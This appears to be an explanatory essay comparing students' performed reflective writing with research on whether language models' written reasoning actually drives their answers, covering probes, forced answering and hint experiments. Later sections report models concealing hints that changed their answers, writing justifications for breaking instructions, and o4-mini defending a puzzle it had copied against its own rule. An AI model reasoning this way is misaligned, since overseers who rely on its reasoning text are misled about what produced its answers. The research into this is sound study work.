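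Genua found a correlation of 0.375 between students' scores on a set of questions about grading and their scores on a set about honesty, and concludes that grading is related to honesty. This evidence is weak, partly because answers within each set were only weakly related to each other (internal consistencies of 0.115 and 0.215, where researchers usually want at least 0.70). The survey also did not compare students whose journals were graded with students whose journals weren't. When Genua asked directly whether grading makes honesty difficult, the average answer was 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to neutral.

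Reflecting on events is different from reporting them honestly. One student might invent a patient, think hard about how she would have treated him, and change her mind about something. She has lied, but she has also reflected. Another might report every detail of a real ward round accurately and add a paragraph of stock regret. That student has only performed reflection, though nothing in the account of the ward is false. A researcher surveying truthfulness would count only the first student's work as a problem.

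### Reflections written by chatbots

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, students have been able to have a chatbot write the stock expressions of regret for them. *Is reflective writing a valid summative assessment in the era of GenAI?* (Furzer and Newton, 2026) reviews 18 publications on using chatbots for reflective writing in the health professions.

An early study in their review is *Can large language models write reflectively* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2023). They prompted ChatGPT in nine ways and compared its reflections with ones that students had written before its release. On a six-point scale, ChatGPT's texts averaged 4.3 and the students' 2.9, with 45 texts of each kind. Furzer and Newton write that neither people nor software could reliably tell the two kinds apart in a larger sample of 180 each, though their summary table lists some success for specially trained software.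 The model was probably GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both long out of date.

Later studies mostly agree that teachers struggle to tell students' reflections from AI-generated ones. Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025), in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, gave 28 medical teachers at Imperial four reflections each. A student had written the opening of each reflection, and either the student or Microsoft's Copilot had written the rest. On average, the teachers identified the author of 2.7 of the four, compared with the 2 expected from guessing. They recognised 79% of the reflections completed by students but only 57% of those completed by Copilot.

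The teachers took spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences as signs of a student, and polish as a sign of AI. When they mistook Copilot's writing for a student's, they often thought the student was excellent. Teachers who judge this way are more likely to suspect a student of using AI if the student reflects deeply and writes well than if the student does neither.

Some results are less discouraging for teachers. In a dental school, three experienced instructors correctly identified texts as human or AI-written about 85% of the time, though the test used only 20 of each. In a very small test of GPT-4o's reflections on radiography placements, markers gave their highest scores for clarity and structure and their lowest for depth and insight. But Croatian researchers found that essays by ChatGPT and Google's Bard contained more emotional language than medical students' essays, so a marker can't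 treat emotional words as evidence of a human author.

Some doctors and students use chatbots to write reflections. In a 2024 survey of 211 British doctors, more than half had used AI, and 37.1% of those had used it to write reflections for their portfolios, the most common use. The Croatian researchers ran 47 student essays through detection software, which flagged 34% as at least partly generated. The flagged essays also resembled the chatbots' essays in wording, but detectors probably rely on similar features, so this is not independent confirmation.

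Furzer and Newton conclude that schools can hardly justify deciding who passes based on written reflections that students produce in their own time. They acknowledge that most of the studies were small, many did not name the chatbot version, and some of the publications were opinion pieces. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, which strengthens the conclusion.

A high mark for a reflective essay used to be some evidence of reflection, because a convincing imitation took thought. Suppose 60% of a class reflect, and 70% of them get a high mark, compared with 30% of those who pretend. Then 78% of the students with high marks have reflected (0.42 / 0.54). If chatbots help the pretenders get high marks 70% of the time, the figure falls to 60%, the same as for the whole class, so a high mark is no longer evidence of reflection. If chatbots help them get high marks 90% of the time, it falls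 to 54%, and a high mark is slight evidence against reflection. A better rubric for the text would not solve this, because people can prepare for any test they know about, and students can give the new rubric to the chatbot.

Schools are also starting to automate the marking. *Developing and Validating a Theory Based & LLM Graded Reflection Assessment Tool* (2026), a project at the University of California, San Francisco, presents a rubric for a language model to apply. If a student there hands in a reflection written by a language model, one model will be grading another model's text.

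A student who uses a chatbot may still have examined her conduct carefully. *Whose Voice is it Anyway?* (Maher, Byszewski and Lochnan, 2026) surveyed students and coaches at Ottawa. One student thought that students should supply the content themselves but could let AI help "put it into words". One coach said that if students generate their posts with AI, the exercise is meaningless and a waste of the coach's time. Only 9.6% of students replied, compared with 52.9% of coaches. Maher and colleagues suggest that students may have feared the consequences of admitting to AI use, but they did not have a usual response rate for comparison.

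### Performance and rationalisation

A student who hands in a generated essay without reading it is clearly performing reflection. Students who write their own insincere essays are harder to tell apart from rationalisers, because both give reasons that did not lead them to their view. But rationalisers are trying to support a conclusion they favour, while performers are trying to meet an expectation or fit a pattern and may not care which conclusion they reach.

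Suppose a student nurse gives a patient his medicine an hour late and has to write about it. If she is performing, her conclusion depends on what her tutor rewards. She writes that she managed her time badly if the tutor rewards confession, or that she was right to see a sicker patient first if the tutor rewards confidence. If she is rationalising, she wants to believe that she did nothing wrong, so she tells either tutor that and changes only her reasons to suit them.

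An audience affects rationalisers too, since people rationalise less in private. But it mainly creates the need for a justification and doesn't determine the conclusion. The nurse could also rationalise and perform at once, by defending her conduct for her own comfort in the format her tutor likes.

Self-criticism is hard to classify. Teachers often encourage students to criticise themselves because they assume it is more honest, but *The futile quest for honesty in reflective writing* (2020) argues that self-criticism can itself be a form of self-enhancement. The nurse might confess that she works slowly because she cares so much about getting things right. She is performing if she writes this because tutors like confessions, and rationalising if she writes it because she would rather see herself as too careful than careless, and comes to believe it.

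A ritual apology can be sincere, but sincere regret is not enough to show that someone has reflected. A surgeon might apologise to a family in words that the hospital's lawyers have approved, and that would have been the same whatever she thought. If she spent the previous night going over the operation, and would have defended herself had she found no error, she is reporting the result of deep reflection. Another surgeon may be just as sincerely sorry without having gone over anything, but if he adds the approved phrase "having reflected on these events", he is performing reflection.

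Habit does not rule out reflection either. Catholics prepare for confession by reviewing the sins they have committed since the last one, and someone may do this every Saturday because she always has. Suppose she was cruel to her brother on Tuesday and told herself that he deserved it. If the review makes her doubt this and call him, she has reflected deeply. If she lists impatience, gossip and laziness every week regardless of what she did, she is performing reflection to fit a pattern, even if no one else will ever hear the list.

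The hardest case is a student who starts by pretending. She needs 500 words by midnight, so she writes, without believing it, that she should have asked an elderly patient what he wanted before arranging his discharge. Looking for a detail to make this convincing, she remembers that he tried twice to say something and she talked over him. She realises that what she wrote is true, and the next day she asks a patient what he wants. Her performance turned into deep reflection as she wrote, but a marker would not see where the change happened. The labels apply to what she was doing at each stage, not to the essay as a whole.

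A change of mind alone would not have meant that the student had reflected, because people can come to believe things just because they have said them, as some people who rationalise do. If she had accepted the sentence only because she had written it, without remembering anything about the patient, her new view would not have depended on what she found. It would have been a better view, but she would not have reached it by reflecting.

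### Whether required exercises can teach reflection

Educators' main reply to the charge that compulsory reflection produces zombies is that people can begin by faking something and come to do it in their own way. De la Croix and Veen see some merit in "going through the motions" and would keep reflection compulsory, partly because students learn from it that reflecting is part of a doctor's job. They describe a colleague who felt as if she was faking it when she first practised as a doctor. By doing what she thought people expected of her, she gained insight and confidence, and eventually found her own way of working. Her story makes the reply plausible, but she was learning to act as a doctor in front of patients, who respond when something goes wrong, and writing an essay gives a student no such feedback.

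Training improves the essays. In *Peer-Reviewed Reflective Writing by Phase II Medical Students* (2025), students received structured guidance and comments from their peers. Raters' average scores for depth rose from 2.9 to 4.4, and scores for following Gibbs' reflective cycle, a standard sequence of steps, rose from 3.0 to 4.7. Students' confidence in writing reflections rose from 2.8 to 4.3. The students may have learned to reflect, but we would expect much the same gains if they had only learned what raters look for. Scores for following the prescribed steps improved most, which slightly favours the second explanation.

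More practice does not always make students more sincere. *Changes in self-reflective thinking level in writing and educational needs* reports surveys of medical students in 2017, during their pre-medical course, and again in 2019. On a scale from 1 (writing absentmindedly) to 5 (writing sincerely and with deep thought), the average fell from 3.16 to 2.74. Their belief that reflective writing helped them develop fell from 3.20 to 2.62. The exercises may not have caused the decline, since medical students are busier than pre-medical students, but two years of them did not prevent it.

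Changing what earns marks may reduce performed reflection. *Can empathy be preserved in medical education?* describes final examination essays in which examiners grade the quality of the analysis, not the student's personal development. A student who reports that she lost her empathy during training can pass if she analyses the loss well. This removes the reward for reporting personal growth, and the researchers think it made students more open. But students must still describe dilemmas, conflicts or challenges to pass, so a student without a good one has a reason to invent one.

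Grierson and colleagues would use the essay to start a conversation between student and teacher instead of grading it. Furzer and Newton also suggest assessing reflection in person, although they warn that this takes staff time. A student can prepare a performance for a conversation too, but a teacher who knows the ward can ask about something the essay left out, such as what the patient was trying to say. A student who never thought about the patient will then have to start thinking or make something up on the spot.

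## Whether a model's written reflection changes its answer

A teacher who doubts a student's essay can only ask her about the ward, but researchers can experiment on a model's reasoning directly. They can stop it halfway, change a line, or restart it fifty times from the same sentence, and see what answer it reaches.

Suppose a model works on the pizza problem that Nagel gave to GPT-4. It counts 310 slices, divides by eight and rounds up to 39 pizzas. Then it writes "Wait, let me check the coaches", counts them again and confirms 39. The check is at least a simple case of deep reflection if finding a mistake in the first count would have led the model to change its answer. If the model would have answered 39 whatever the recount showed, it only performed reflection, by writing what usually follows a first answer.

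Most of the research uses mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where nothing obvious biases the model towards one answer. These experiments are therefore better suited to distinguishing deep from performed reflection than to detecting rationalisation, which researchers usually study by adding a hint to the question.

### Three ways to test the reasoning

In forced answering, researchers cut the reasoning off after different sentences, each time adding a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and recording what the model writes next. If the model already answers 39 just before the "Wait", with as much confidence as at the end, the check added nothing to that answer. In a variant, researchers let the model continue freely from each cut many times and count how often it reaches 39.

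Researchers can also alter or remove a single step, for example by changing six coaches to nine in the recount, and then ask for the answer. If the answer changes, the model was using that step. If it stays the same, the model either ignored the step or had enough correct information elsewhere.

Researchers can also use a probe, without changing the text. They collect the model's internal activity from many unfinished pieces of reasoning, label each with the answer the model eventually gave, and train the probe to predict that answer. They then apply the probe to new reasoning, line by line. As with other probes, accurate predictions show only that the internal activity contains information about the answer.

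### Answers that arrive early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used forced answering and probes on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and includes many questions that require only recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For comparison, another language model read the reasoning up to each point and named the option the tested model had settled on, or replied that it could not tell.

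On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers accurately predicted the model's eventual answer from the start, but the reader could not identify that answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods were much less accurate at first and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model's internal activity already strongly indicates an answer but the text continues as if the question were open.

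To measure this, they compare how quickly the probe and the reader improve. Suppose that over a piece of reasoning the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90, while the reader's rises from 0.10 to 0.90. The probe gains 0.10 and the reader 0.80, a difference of 0.70. The reader has learned a great deal from the text, but the text has added little to what the probe could already detect. If both had risen from 0.30 to 0.90, the difference would be zero. The published measure compares the slopes of smoothed accuracy curves in each twentieth of the reasoning and averages the results.

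| | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the difference almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 but fell by only about half for GPT-OSS. The measure can also miss concealment because it compares improvements, not levels. If the probe stayed at 0.90 and the reader at 0.10, neither would improve, so the measure would be zero even though the text concealed the answer throughout.

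In one performative example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the eventual answer was above 90% from the first step. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. For another question, the model had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's prediction was at first the answer that would be correct in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

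"Performative" in this sense covers more than performed reflection. The manager might be 95% sure of her decision before she reopens the work sample and still be willing to reverse it, so an early answer alone does not show that she only performed reflection.

Boppana and colleagues also examined the steps where DeepSeek-R1 seemed to change course while answering MMLU-Redux questions. The reader labelled each step in which the model backtracked, reconsidered something or announced a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These responses contained 20 such steps per thousand, compared with 45 in the others. Backtracking alone occurred in about one step per thousand in the high-confidence responses and three per thousand in the others.

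So these moments are more common when the model's internal activity is unsettled, but the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts is too strong. If both groups had the same number of steps, about 31% of the apparent changes of course (20 of 65) would come from responses in which the probe's reading stayed steady. Difficult questions may also cause both the uncertainty and the backtracking, without either causing the other.

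The timing of the shifts is inconclusive. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20 points in the probe's leading answer within ten steps of a change of course. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, which suggests the text followed the internal change. For GPT-OSS, the text tended to come before the internal change. The results also changed a lot with a different window or threshold.

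Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three smaller open models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. The text after the boundary was full of hedging and rechecking, but confidence in the answer hardly changed.

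They then altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. Changing half the numbers reduced these figures to 27% and 72%.

This comparison is biased towards finding that the later text has no effect on the answer. When the researchers altered the early numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so no later check could have corrected the error. When they altered the later numbers, the model could still use the sound early reasoning. The experiment shows that the early part is enough to produce the answer, but not that the later checks would have missed an early mistake.

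### Steps with little effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, come closer to testing that. They give each step a True Thinking Score, based on how much the step affects the probability that the model gives its original answer. They change numbers in the step by small random amounts, and they do the same to all the earlier steps, which they call the context. After each version they force an answer. If *P* is the probability of the original answer, the score is:

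½ × ( |*P*(context intact, step intact) − *P*(context intact, step altered)| + |*P*(context altered, step intact) − *P*(context altered, step altered)| )

The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when everything before it is sound, and the second measures whether the step can restore the model's original answer when the earlier numbers are wrong.

Suppose that in the pizza problem, with the earlier lines intact, the model answers 39 with probability 0.95 if the recount is also intact and 0.93 if it is altered, a difference of 0.02. Suppose also that when the earlier lines contain wrong numbers, these probabilities fall to 0.40 and 0.10, a difference of 0.30. The score is the average of the two differences, 0.16. The recount has almost no effect when the earlier lines are right, but it makes the correct answer much more likely when they are wrong.

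Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. They called a step "decorative" if it had little effect, and counted those that scored 0.005 or less, meaning the two differences added up to at most one percentage point. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of the steps written by the largest model, Kimi-K2.6, were decorative by this measure. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer such steps.

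Some self-checks did not affect the model's answer. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier lines but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer. In another, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer. Adjusting a model's internal activity while it processed a check could also make it use a check it would otherwise have ignored. Whether a model uses a check therefore depends on more than the check's wording.

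The score can underrate a step that becomes useful later, because the researchers make the model answer immediately after that step. For example, a line that sets up an equation may not change the model's immediate answer, even if the model needs that line to solve the equation later. This may help explain why most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave Nemotron3-Super-120B the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy on MATH, whereas its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. But the remaining steps may contain results that the model worked out in the deleted ones, so it might not have been able to write them otherwise.

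They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened reasoning. On MATH, the average length of its output fell from 732 to 488 tokens (words or fragments of words), while its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but by these figures it is 33%. The smaller reduction is still good evidence that the model had been writing more than it needed.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, let the model continue freely instead of forcing an answer. They restart it 50 times before and after each step and compare how often it reaches its original answer. They call the difference the step's "advantage", and call a step consequential if they are confident that it changes this rate by more than ten percentage points.

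A model's solution to a geometry problem contained two self-checks that looked much the same. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change the probability of its eventual answer. Later, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of one point. This led it to find a wrong sign, and the probability of its eventual answer, which was correct, rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader might guess that the second check mattered more because it was more specific, but could not tell how much it mattered from the text alone.

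Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off and an even smaller share with it on. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps by reading the solutions, even the best judge did poorly. Judges the researchers trained for the task did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but missed most of the consequential steps in correct solutions.

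A step with no advantage can still be necessary. Suppose a model must evaluate a long logical expression and always gets it right. No step improves its chances, because it will succeed from any starting point, but it may still have to work through each part. With thinking mode, 61% of responses were likely to succeed from the first step, up from 24%. Du and colleagues describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the model kept reasoning each time they restarted it, so the increase may only mean that its reasoning reliably works.

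### Going back over a finished answer

Everyday reflection often begins after someone has an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of reflection in eight reasoning models, using 3,427 responses from each model across five mathematics benchmarks. They had another language model mark each point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

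More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These reflections seem to be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues cut long solutions off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, and trained two other models on the results. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflections covered fewer problems. Models trained on solutions with six answers scored about four points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections accounted for 0.3.

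Kang and colleagues varied the share of training problems whose solutions corrected a mistake, from none to all, but the models became no better at correcting their own mistakes. They suggest that a solution with several reflections shows a model several ways to approach the same problem. If so, training on reflections that did not change one model's answer may still help another model get the answer right the first time.

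In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a more open task than solving mathematics problems, which have a single right answer. The models had to produce new trick questions like the one about the bat and the ball, each with a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, without copying from existing tests. In half the sessions the models invented questions, and in the other half they looked for suitable puzzles that already existed. Three language models judged the results, and a question failed if any judge found a fault.

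Of the first 256 questions, 59 passed. The models then explained what was wrong with each failed question, wrote themselves advice and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. But the researchers kept every question that had already passed, so the rate could not fall. It would have risen even if the reflection was useless, as long as some second attempts succeeded by luck.

The share of failed questions that the models replaced successfully is a fairer measure. By the published averages, it was about 27%, close to the 23% of first attempts that passed. When the models had to invent questions, 13% of second attempts succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they looked for existing puzzles, second attempts did better, at 44% compared with 29%. The failed questions may have come from harder sessions, so comparing first and second attempts this way is rough.

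When a second attempt failed, it had the same type of fault as the first in 85% of cases, compared with about 75% expected by chance. Telling the models only to try again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it must not copy from existing tests, then chose a well-known puzzle from one of them. On its second attempt, it defended that choice and submitted the puzzle again.

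The judges agreed only moderately with human markers (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Later work finds similar weaknesses in agents that operate a computer through typed commands, even though these agents can test their work by running it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten such agents checked their completed work in 99.5% of cases. Many errors remained after the checks, and the agents repaired only about half of those they detected.

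### Where the studies seem to disagree

Scalena and colleagues found that the amount of idle reasoning depended more on the kind of model than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a large effect. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Scalena and colleagues discarded every response where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. We would expect the most performative text on such questions, and MMLU-Redux probably contains many of them.

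Other results also suggest that difficulty matters. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in nearly all responses to hard competition problems, but in fewer responses to easier ones. Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more often on easy problems, perhaps because they reached a first answer early and had plenty of room left to repeat it.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) associates reflection with harder problems and wrong answers, which seems to contradict this last finding, but it measures reflection differently. It counts words such as "wait" and "hmm", while Kang and colleagues count the times a model returns to an answer. A model that is stuck on a hard problem may write "wait" thirty times before it has any answer to return to, while one that solves an easy problem at once may confirm its answer five times without using the word.

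The word "wait" can serve different purposes depending on where it appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses before and after the jump in the answer's probability. The early ones usually extend or reconsider the reasoning, while the later ones tend to introduce a restatement or a double check. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) classifies a response as reflective only if the model verifies, reconsiders or corrects something, without relying on such words. A brief expression of doubt or confidence does not count.

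Findings also depend on the size of the unit that researchers study. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped the links between individual statements in 1,260 responses. The reasoning models averaged 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 checks of the whole answer per response. They cite earlier work in which most checks of the whole answer just restated it.

The checks of intermediate steps were more productive. When a model explicitly corrected a statement, the original was right 64% of the time and the correction 84%. The correction was also more likely to lead to a correct final answer, in 20% of cases compared with 5%. Kang and colleagues would miss many of these corrections because they look only at what happens after the first answer. This removes much of the apparent conflict, because models can correct themselves often while they work and still seldom change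 a finished answer.

But Lee and colleagues linked steps according to what each one appears to build on in the text. They compared these links with a causal test that blocks the model's access to one step while it processes another. The test predicted the links little better than choosing the nearest steps did. A correction may therefore appear from the text to support the final answer without having produced it.

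Some experiments prompt a model to reflect more, instead of measuring the effect of the reflection it has already written. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports tests in which researchers let a model answer, then appended the word "Wait" and let it continue. In some cases its success rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, and in others it fell or stayed the same. Additional reflection can therefore change a model's answers a great deal, but it doesn't reliably improve them.

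Part of that variation depends on how often the first answers are right. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined a set of questions on which instructions to reflect made performance worse overall. On easy questions, reflection helped only if most, but not all, of the model's original answers were wrong. On hard questions, it helped more consistently and made performance worse only if all the original answers were right. This fits the earlier calculation about people, in which someone who is usually right gains from reflection only if she rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one.

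### Confirmation, safeguards and settled answers

A check that confirms an answer can be worth making. Checks can raise accuracy even if they leave nearly every answer unchanged, provided the few changes they make are mostly corrections. So the finding in *First Try Matters* that more than 90% of checks left the answer unchanged does not show that the checks are useless.

A fairer test of these reflections is how many mistakes they correct. Kang and colleagues built a system that stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached its first answer. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. About 35% of the early answers were wrong, so the reasoning that normally follows had been fixing roughly a sixth of them, after allowing for any right answers it spoiled. We would hope for more from a careful check, but the later reasoning clearly has some effect.

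The value of a confirmation also depends on how strict the checker is. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports that a model judged its own solutions sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did. Because of this leniency, self-checking did more harm than good. If a model approves nearly everything it writes, its approval adds little, even when it has rechecked every line.

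A step that the model did not use may still be a safeguard, needed only when the earlier reasoning contains a mistake. To test for this, researchers have to introduce mistakes. The second half of the True Thinking Score does this by corrupting the earlier numbers, so a check with a very low score failed to help even when there were mistakes to correct. This is stronger evidence that a step has no effect than an unchanged answer in forced answering, where the earlier reasoning was usually sound.

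This evidence still covers only small numerical mistakes. A check that fails to correct a wrong digit might still catch a misread question. Scalena and colleagues add that text after the commitment boundary could have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as helping the model with follow-up questions.

Evidence from probes is hard to interpret because a probe may be able to read an answer that the model hasn't settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model's internal activity must encode an option's name just before the model writes it. If the reasoning is about to mention option B, and B is also the final answer, the probe may succeed by detecting the next word rather than a decision.

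To separate the two, Han and colleagues trained similar probes to predict either the next option mentioned or the final answer, and tested them just before the model named a wrong option. On an artificial logic puzzle, the probes were right 97% of the time about the next option Qwen3.5-4B would mention, but only 22% of the time about its final answer, barely better than the 19% expected from guessing.

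They got the opposite result with Qwen3-8B and exam questions like those in *Reasoning Theater*. There, the probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option did so by 23. The probe could detect the final answer even before the text had referred to any option. So Han and colleagues' objection probably does not account for the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, so we do not know which difference reversed the result.

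An answer that a probe reads from a model can also differ from the one the model would give. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tracked the answers models gave when asked at successive points in a calculation. These usually became reliably correct only near the end. The paper warns that a probe's early success does not show that the model prefers the answer at that point or would keep it after more reasoning. Forced answering, which asks the model directly, avoids part of this problem, but it may push the model to commit to an answer when it would otherwise have kept weighing the options.

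The best evidence that an early signal influences a model's decision comes from experiments that change the signal. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that must decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. A probe of the model's internal activity could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed that activity in the opposite direction, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test.

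At the lower figure, the written reasoning could still matter a good deal, but the higher figure suggests that the early signal largely determines the choice in some settings. When the decision changed, the model's reasoning often supported the new choice instead of arguing against it.

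## Rationalisation in language models

If a model's reasoning changes to support whatever the model decides, that reasoning looks a lot like rationalisation. Most researchers who study this try to change the model's answer with a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one of the options, then compare the two answers.

### One question asked twice

Suppose a model gets two versions of a question that asks which of Earth, Jupiter, Saturn and Mars has the shortest day. The second version adds a hint that an expert indicates Jupiter. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, call the response "motivated" if the model answers Saturn without the hint and Jupiter with it, and "resistant" if it answers Saturn both times. If it answers Jupiter both times, they call the response "aligned", because the model agrees with the hint but did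 not need it. Models rarely switch to an option that the hint did not favour.

Jupiter is the correct answer. It turns once in just under ten hours, and Saturn takes about ten and a half. A model could give this same argument in a motivated response or an aligned one, and it would be equally good in both. The reader needs to know what the model would have answered without the hint, which the first version of the question shows. This is close to Test B, but Test B is about whether the same reasons would have seemed good enough, and the paired questions show only whether the answer would have been the same.

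Comparing one answer given with a hint to one given without it can mislead, so Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ask the question four times without the hint. They count a hint as influential only if the model gives the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four attempts without it.

### What probes detect before and after the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Their questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), AQuA (algebra problems), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They hinted at every option in turn, including the right one, and used three kinds of hint:

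- An expert indicates an answer ("sycophancy").
- The conversation shows the model as having already given an answer, and the user asks it to explain its reasoning ("consistency").
- A tag in the question's formatting marks one option as correct ("metadata").

The consistency hint resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. This hint produced more motivated responses than any other, and the metadata hint produced the fewest. The models followed the hints least often on algebra and most often on everyday knowledge. Gemma, the smallest model, followed them more often than the other two.

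The researchers then trained probes to identify the motivated responses using the model's internal activity. For expert and metadata hints, they discarded responses containing "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the reasoning did not openly mention the hint. They did not filter the consistency responses this way, so some may refer to the earlier answer.

Each probe's score, called AUC, is how often it would rate a randomly chosen motivated response above a randomly chosen response of another kind. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect probe scores 100%. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes scored between 65% and 82%, depending on the model, the questions and the hint.

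A second comparison tested the probes against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, at separating motivated from aligned responses. GPT-5-nano received the question, the hint, all the reasoning and the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

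In one example, Qwen answered A to a science question. When a tag marked B as correct, Qwen switched to B and argued for it without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano judged that the tag had not motivated the answer, while the probe scored the response 0.954 out of 1.

The comparison was uneven because the probes had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. It is also unclear what the probes detect. By definition, motivated and aligned responses differ only in what the model would have answered without the hint. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the hint conflicts with the answer the model already leans towards, which would not show that anything distorted the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features help to cause the answer.

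They also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. The probes worked even when the model had rejected the hint.

For Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert hint, the researchers tracked this information through the reasoning. In one middle layer, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell almost to chance halfway through, and was back at 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But even at the low point, the hint could still have been influencing the answer through the sentences the model had already written.

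### Accurate reports of bent reasoning

Researchers often call reasoning unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer, and some also call it motivated, but these are different faults. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that models whose training conflicted with later instructions wrote plausible justifications for breaking those instructions. They also point out that a text can faithfully record motivated reasoning.

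| | Nothing bent the reasoning towards Jupiter | A hint bent the reasoning towards Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| The text reports what produced the answer | The model compares the two planets' rotation periods and writes down the comparison | The model writes that an expert favours Jupiter, so it will look for reasons to agree |
| The text leaves it out or invents something else | The model answers from a quiz it saw in training, but writes a comparison it did not use | The model would have chosen Saturn, but writes only that Jupiter turns faster |

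The model that conceals the hint and argues for Jupiter is the one that may be rationalising. The model that says it is looking for supporting reasons may be just as one-sided, but its readers know to discount the argument. The model that claims to remember the quiz has invented an account of how it reached its answer, which is closer to confabulation.

Some cases fall between genuine reasoning and rationalisation. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a hint can influence many small choices, such as which fact the model brings up or whether it rechecks what it has just written. Each step may still contribute to the answer, so the text reports the steps accurately but omits the hint's influence on them.

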